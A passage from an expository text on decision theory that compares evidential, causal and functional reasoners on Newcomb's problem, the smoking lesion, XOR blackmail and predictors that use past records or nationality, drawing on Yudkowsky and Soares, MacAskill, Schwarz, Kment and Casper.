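E(V | both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

(Yudkowsky and Soares's paper prints $999,000 for the first of these, apparently by mistake.) She takes one box. Since the lesion problem has the same table, she also refrains from smoking, even though smoking would do her no harm. Topper points out that by this reasoning, people should give up coffee if a gene made some of them both like coffee and more likely to get cancer.

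A causal reasoner evaluates an act by intervening on it. In her calculation, the probability p that box B is full is the same whatever she does, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, and she takes both. Smoking is likewise worth $1,000 more than refraining, so she smokes.

A functional reasoner sets the output of her decision function. In Newcomb's problem the prediction changes along with her act, so she gets the evidentialist's figures of $990,000 and $11,000 and takes one box. The lesion problem takes more work, because the lesion operates by changing what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that people with the lesion value smoking at $1,000 and that people without it slightly dislike smoking. These preferences lead to two different decision functions, and the agent doesn't know which of them she is using. Let p now be the probability that she has the lesion,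 and q the probability that she would smoke if she didn't. For the function of someone who likes smoking, the two outputs are worth:

Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The $10,000 is the value of a 1% chance of escaping cancer, and the $990,000 is the value of a 99% chance. Smoking is better by p × $1,000, because this function controls what she does only if she has the lesion. If one person in five has the lesion, the difference is $200. The probability of the lesion is p in both lines, since the function's output can't give her a lesion or remove one.

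The lesion can't change the function's output either. In the workshop version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein argue that it would be a mistake to draw an arrow from a lesion to the function, because a function always has the same output for the same input. A lesion can only affect which function a person uses, or whether it controls her act. In their example, an assassin aims at a despot. One person in five has a lesion that steadies the nerve but makes the hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and everyone who shoots misses. Of the rest, 10% shoot, and everyone who shoots hits. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and holding fire 0.

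Two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so conditioning on shooting gives an expected value of about −16.7, and an evidentialist holds fire. But suppose some people shoot or hold fire automatically, with or without the lesion, and one in five of the others has the lesion. Then deciding to shoot is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 whenever the decision has any effect, and a functional reasoner shoots. Soares and Levinstein say that other details could lead to other answers. The advice therefore depends on how the lesion works, which can't be inferred from the figures for shooting.

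### The tickle defence and the blackmail letter

Evidentialists have a reply to the lesion problem, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed and which goes by the name of the tickle defence. If the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, an agent who notices the craving (the "tickle") already has the bad news. The craving screens off smoking from the lesion:

P(cancer | craving and smokes) = P(cancer | craving and refrains)

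She then learns nothing more about her health from smoking, so she may as well smoke. The same defence leads her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if she can tell beforehand what she is disposed to do.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the lesion problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They agree with Eells that it is contrived, since the agent has to be unsure of her own desires. They also think it is unfair to evidentialists. In a population of evidentialists nobody would smoke, so smoking would not correlate with the lesion. For the table to be accurate, an evidentialist would have to live among people who decide differently from her, without knowing it. These are reasons not to use the lesion against evidentialism, but the renaming argument still holds, because it only needs two stories that fit the same probabilities.

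As a replacement, Yudkowsky and Soares use XOR blackmail, which Soares had earlier published with Benja Fallenstein. ("XOR" means "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.) An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. He sends the letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not pay. The letter explains all this.

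| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

When the letter arrives, there are certainly no termites if she pays, and there certainly are if she refuses. An evidentialist therefore compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays, even though paying does not get rid of termites. If one house in ten has termites, people who would pay lose an average of $100,900, while people who would refuse lose an average of $100,000.

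As in the calculator collection, the correlation comes from a common effect. Here that effect is the letter, which depends on both the termites and the agent's disposition. The tickle defence doesn't help, because even if the agent knows everything about her own motives, the letter still links paying to a sound house. *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses the letter instead of the lesion for this reason, and also because the letter case doesn't require the agent to be unsure of her desires.

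Causal and functional reasoners both refuse to pay, but they disagree about what would have happened if the agent had paid. Suppose she has termites and has received the letter. The causal reasoner imagines that she would still have received it, which means that an infallible predictor would have made a mistake. The functional reasoner imagines that the letter would not have come. In the functional reasoner's graph, the decision function has an arrow to the letter but none to the termites. So even when there is a predictor, something can correlate with the agent's choice without depending on that choice, and we have to check each arrow separately.

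### Does the dependence matter to choice?

A causal theorist can accept that the prediction would have been different if the agent's decision function had given a different output, and still deny that this matters when the agent chooses, because the money is already in box B or it isn't. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz bases the simplest argument for taking both boxes on the principle that we should not choose an act if we know that some identifiable alternative would make us better off. Someone who takes one box knows that taking both would have given her $1,000 more.

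Schwarz's *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)* describes the other well-known argument, in which a friend has looked inside box B. Whatever she has seen, she would want the agent to take both boxes. It seems strange to do the opposite of what a better-informed friend is certain to recommend.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such arguments assume the causal theorist's reading of "would". On their own reading, if the agent had taken both boxes, box B would probably have been empty. They say that keeping the prediction fixed while changing the act is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. A causal theorist could accept this comparison. We made the same kind of supposition when we tampered with the Paris display and left the sum alone, and it was the right one for working out what tampering would do. The question is whether an agent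 who is deciding should think of her act as a change to one display or as a change to the sum. The graph can represent either change, but it doesn't determine which she should use.

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* discusses a bet, devised by Arif Ahmed, that is harder for causal theorists. An agent is certain that the world is deterministic. She can raise her arm or keep it down, and either act is a bet on the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature together guarantee that she will keep it down. Raising it pays $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. Keeping it down pays $1 if the proposition is true and loses $10 if it is false. She can't affect yesterday, so a causal reasoner raises her arm, which is better by $9 either way. But if she raises it, the proposition is false and she is sure to lose $1, whereas if she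 had kept it down, she would have been sure to win $1.

Kment agrees with Ahmed that she should keep her arm down. He thinks an agent should reason like an evidentialist assuming that facts outside her influence determine her act, and like a causal theorist assuming that they don't. She should then average the two results, weighted by how likely she finds each assumption. This proposal doesn't mention functions or computations, so even a convincing counterexample to causal decision theory isn't automatically an argument for subjunctive dependence.

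### Predictors that don't model the agent

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that Newcomb's predictor builds some representation of the agent, such as a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. A predictor could use many other methods, and whether its prediction depends on the agent's decision function varies with the method.

| How the predictor works | Route from the function to the prediction | Does the prediction depend on the function? |
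|---|---|---|
| Simulates the agent or reasons accurately about how she decides | Function → model → prediction | Yes |
| Counts her choices in 100 earlier rounds | Function → earlier choices → record → prediction | Yes, if the function had the same input in those rounds |
| Asks which country she comes from | Usually none | No, or only slightly |
| Scans her for a lesion that affects choices | None | No |

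MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that most predictors would not model the agent at all. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English both, and the predictor might only ask where the agent is from. An agent who follows functional decision theory would then treat the correlation as a mere statistical regularity and take both boxes. MacAskill thinks this would happen in the vast majority of Newcomb problems. He argues that the theory would then lose much of its motivation, because the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. He also notes that the predictor only has to do better than chance. With these payoffs, an evidentialist takes one box if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

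The nationality example is less damaging than it looks. If the predictor fills the box for every Scot and for nobody else, a Scot gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. An Englishwoman gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking one. Even an evidentialist should take both if she knows her nationality, because it screens off her choice from the prediction. The correlation could sway only someone who didn't know her nationality. She would be in much the same position as the smoker who can't detect her lesion.

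Some traits may involve the decision function a little. In his comments on MacAskill's post, Demski imagines that the agent is one of the 10% of Scots who read a certain fairy tale as children, and that the tale helps explain why these readers take both boxes. If her way of deciding had led her to take one box, the other readers might have done the same, and the predictor's statistics about Scots would have been slightly different. But a 10% shift might not change his prediction. Demski is willing to say that some problems are Newcomb problems for an evidentialist but not for a functional reasoner, who should then take both boxes.

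Another of MacAskill's predictors paints the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour and that she will struggle to leave the box behind. This case is harder to classify. The predictor relies on a fact about how she responds to what she sees, which could count as a very crude model of her decision function, even though he isn't simulating her.

### Small changes in the predictor

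MacAskill also objects that the theory's advice can depend on tiny differences. Suppose a physical process S, similar to the lesion, makes people inclined to take one box and also causes money to appear in box B. A functional reasoner takes both boxes. Now suppose that S no longer affects the box directly, but someone examines S, sees that it will make the agent take one box, and puts the money in. MacAskill expects a functional theorist to recommend one box because there is now a predictor, and he finds this change in advice arbitrary.

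She doesn't have to switch. As the commenter Vaniver replied under his post, S still comes before the decision in the graph, so the output of the agent's function makes no difference to S. Similarly, a doctor who sees the lesion on a scan can predict that the patient will smoke, but the prediction depends on the lesion, not on the patient's decision function.

In MacAskill's other version, S becomes more complicated and more like an agent by small steps, until it is a full model of the person deciding. At some step the advice has to change, as it did for the agent and her brother. Both acts are worth the same at that point, so someone who misjudges it slightly loses very little. This reply works if the agent is unsure whether S computes her function, but not if there is no fact about whether it does halfway along the series, which is MacAskill's objection about implementation again.

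### A record of 100 earlier choices

Suppose a predictor has watched the agent play 100 earlier rounds and fills box B if she took one box in more than 50 of them. He knows nothing about how she thinks. He and the agent don't seem to be computing the same function, so a strict reading of the 2017 definition suggests that his prediction doesn't depend on her choice.

Stephen Casper, who supports functional decision theory, sees predictions from past behaviour as a gap in the definition. He proposes that a predictor subjunctively depends on an agent to the extent that the predictor relies on correlations that would survive any change to the agent's program. Suppose 99% of brown-eyed people take one box and a predictor looks only at eye colour. If we give a brown-eyed agent a program that takes both boxes, the prediction stays the same and is now wrong, so the correlation does not survive. If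 the predictor instead infers the agent's program from her behaviour, changing the program changes the prediction, and the correlation survives.

A defender of the original definition has replied that it also covers the 100 rounds. The same decision function produced the earlier choices and the present one, so they all depend on it, and the prediction depends causally on the earlier choices. If the function's output had been "both boxes", she would have taken both boxes in every round, and the predictor would have left box B empty.

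This reply works only if the function has the same input every time. If the agent remembers the earlier rounds, her input in round 101 differs from all the earlier ones, and a functional reasoner sets only the output for the input she now has. If she took one box in all 100 rounds, she can suppose that she takes both this time without supposing that her past choices were different. Box B is then full either way, and she should take both. This assumes that she can change one output and leave the others alone. Schwarz raised the question of whether that is possible for decision functions, and the same question arose for addition in the Lima calculator example. Casper also thinks that an agent who can change her strategy between rounds should not treat the prediction as depending on her present choice.

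An agent who expects to play many more rounds has a different reason to take one box, because her choice goes into the record. Her best plan is to take one box slightly more than half the time and both boxes otherwise. The predictor will keep filling box B, and she will average close to $1,000,500 per round. A causal reasoner could follow the same plan, since each choice helps cause later predictions.

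Casper's definition works well for predictors but not for the two calculators or the two players who reason alike, because changing one program doesn't change the other. Supposing that one of them used a different function had the same problem. Casper describes functional decision theory as using causal decision theory to choose a program, and he tests whether the effects of that choice reach the predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent takes her program as given and asks what would follow if it gave a different output.
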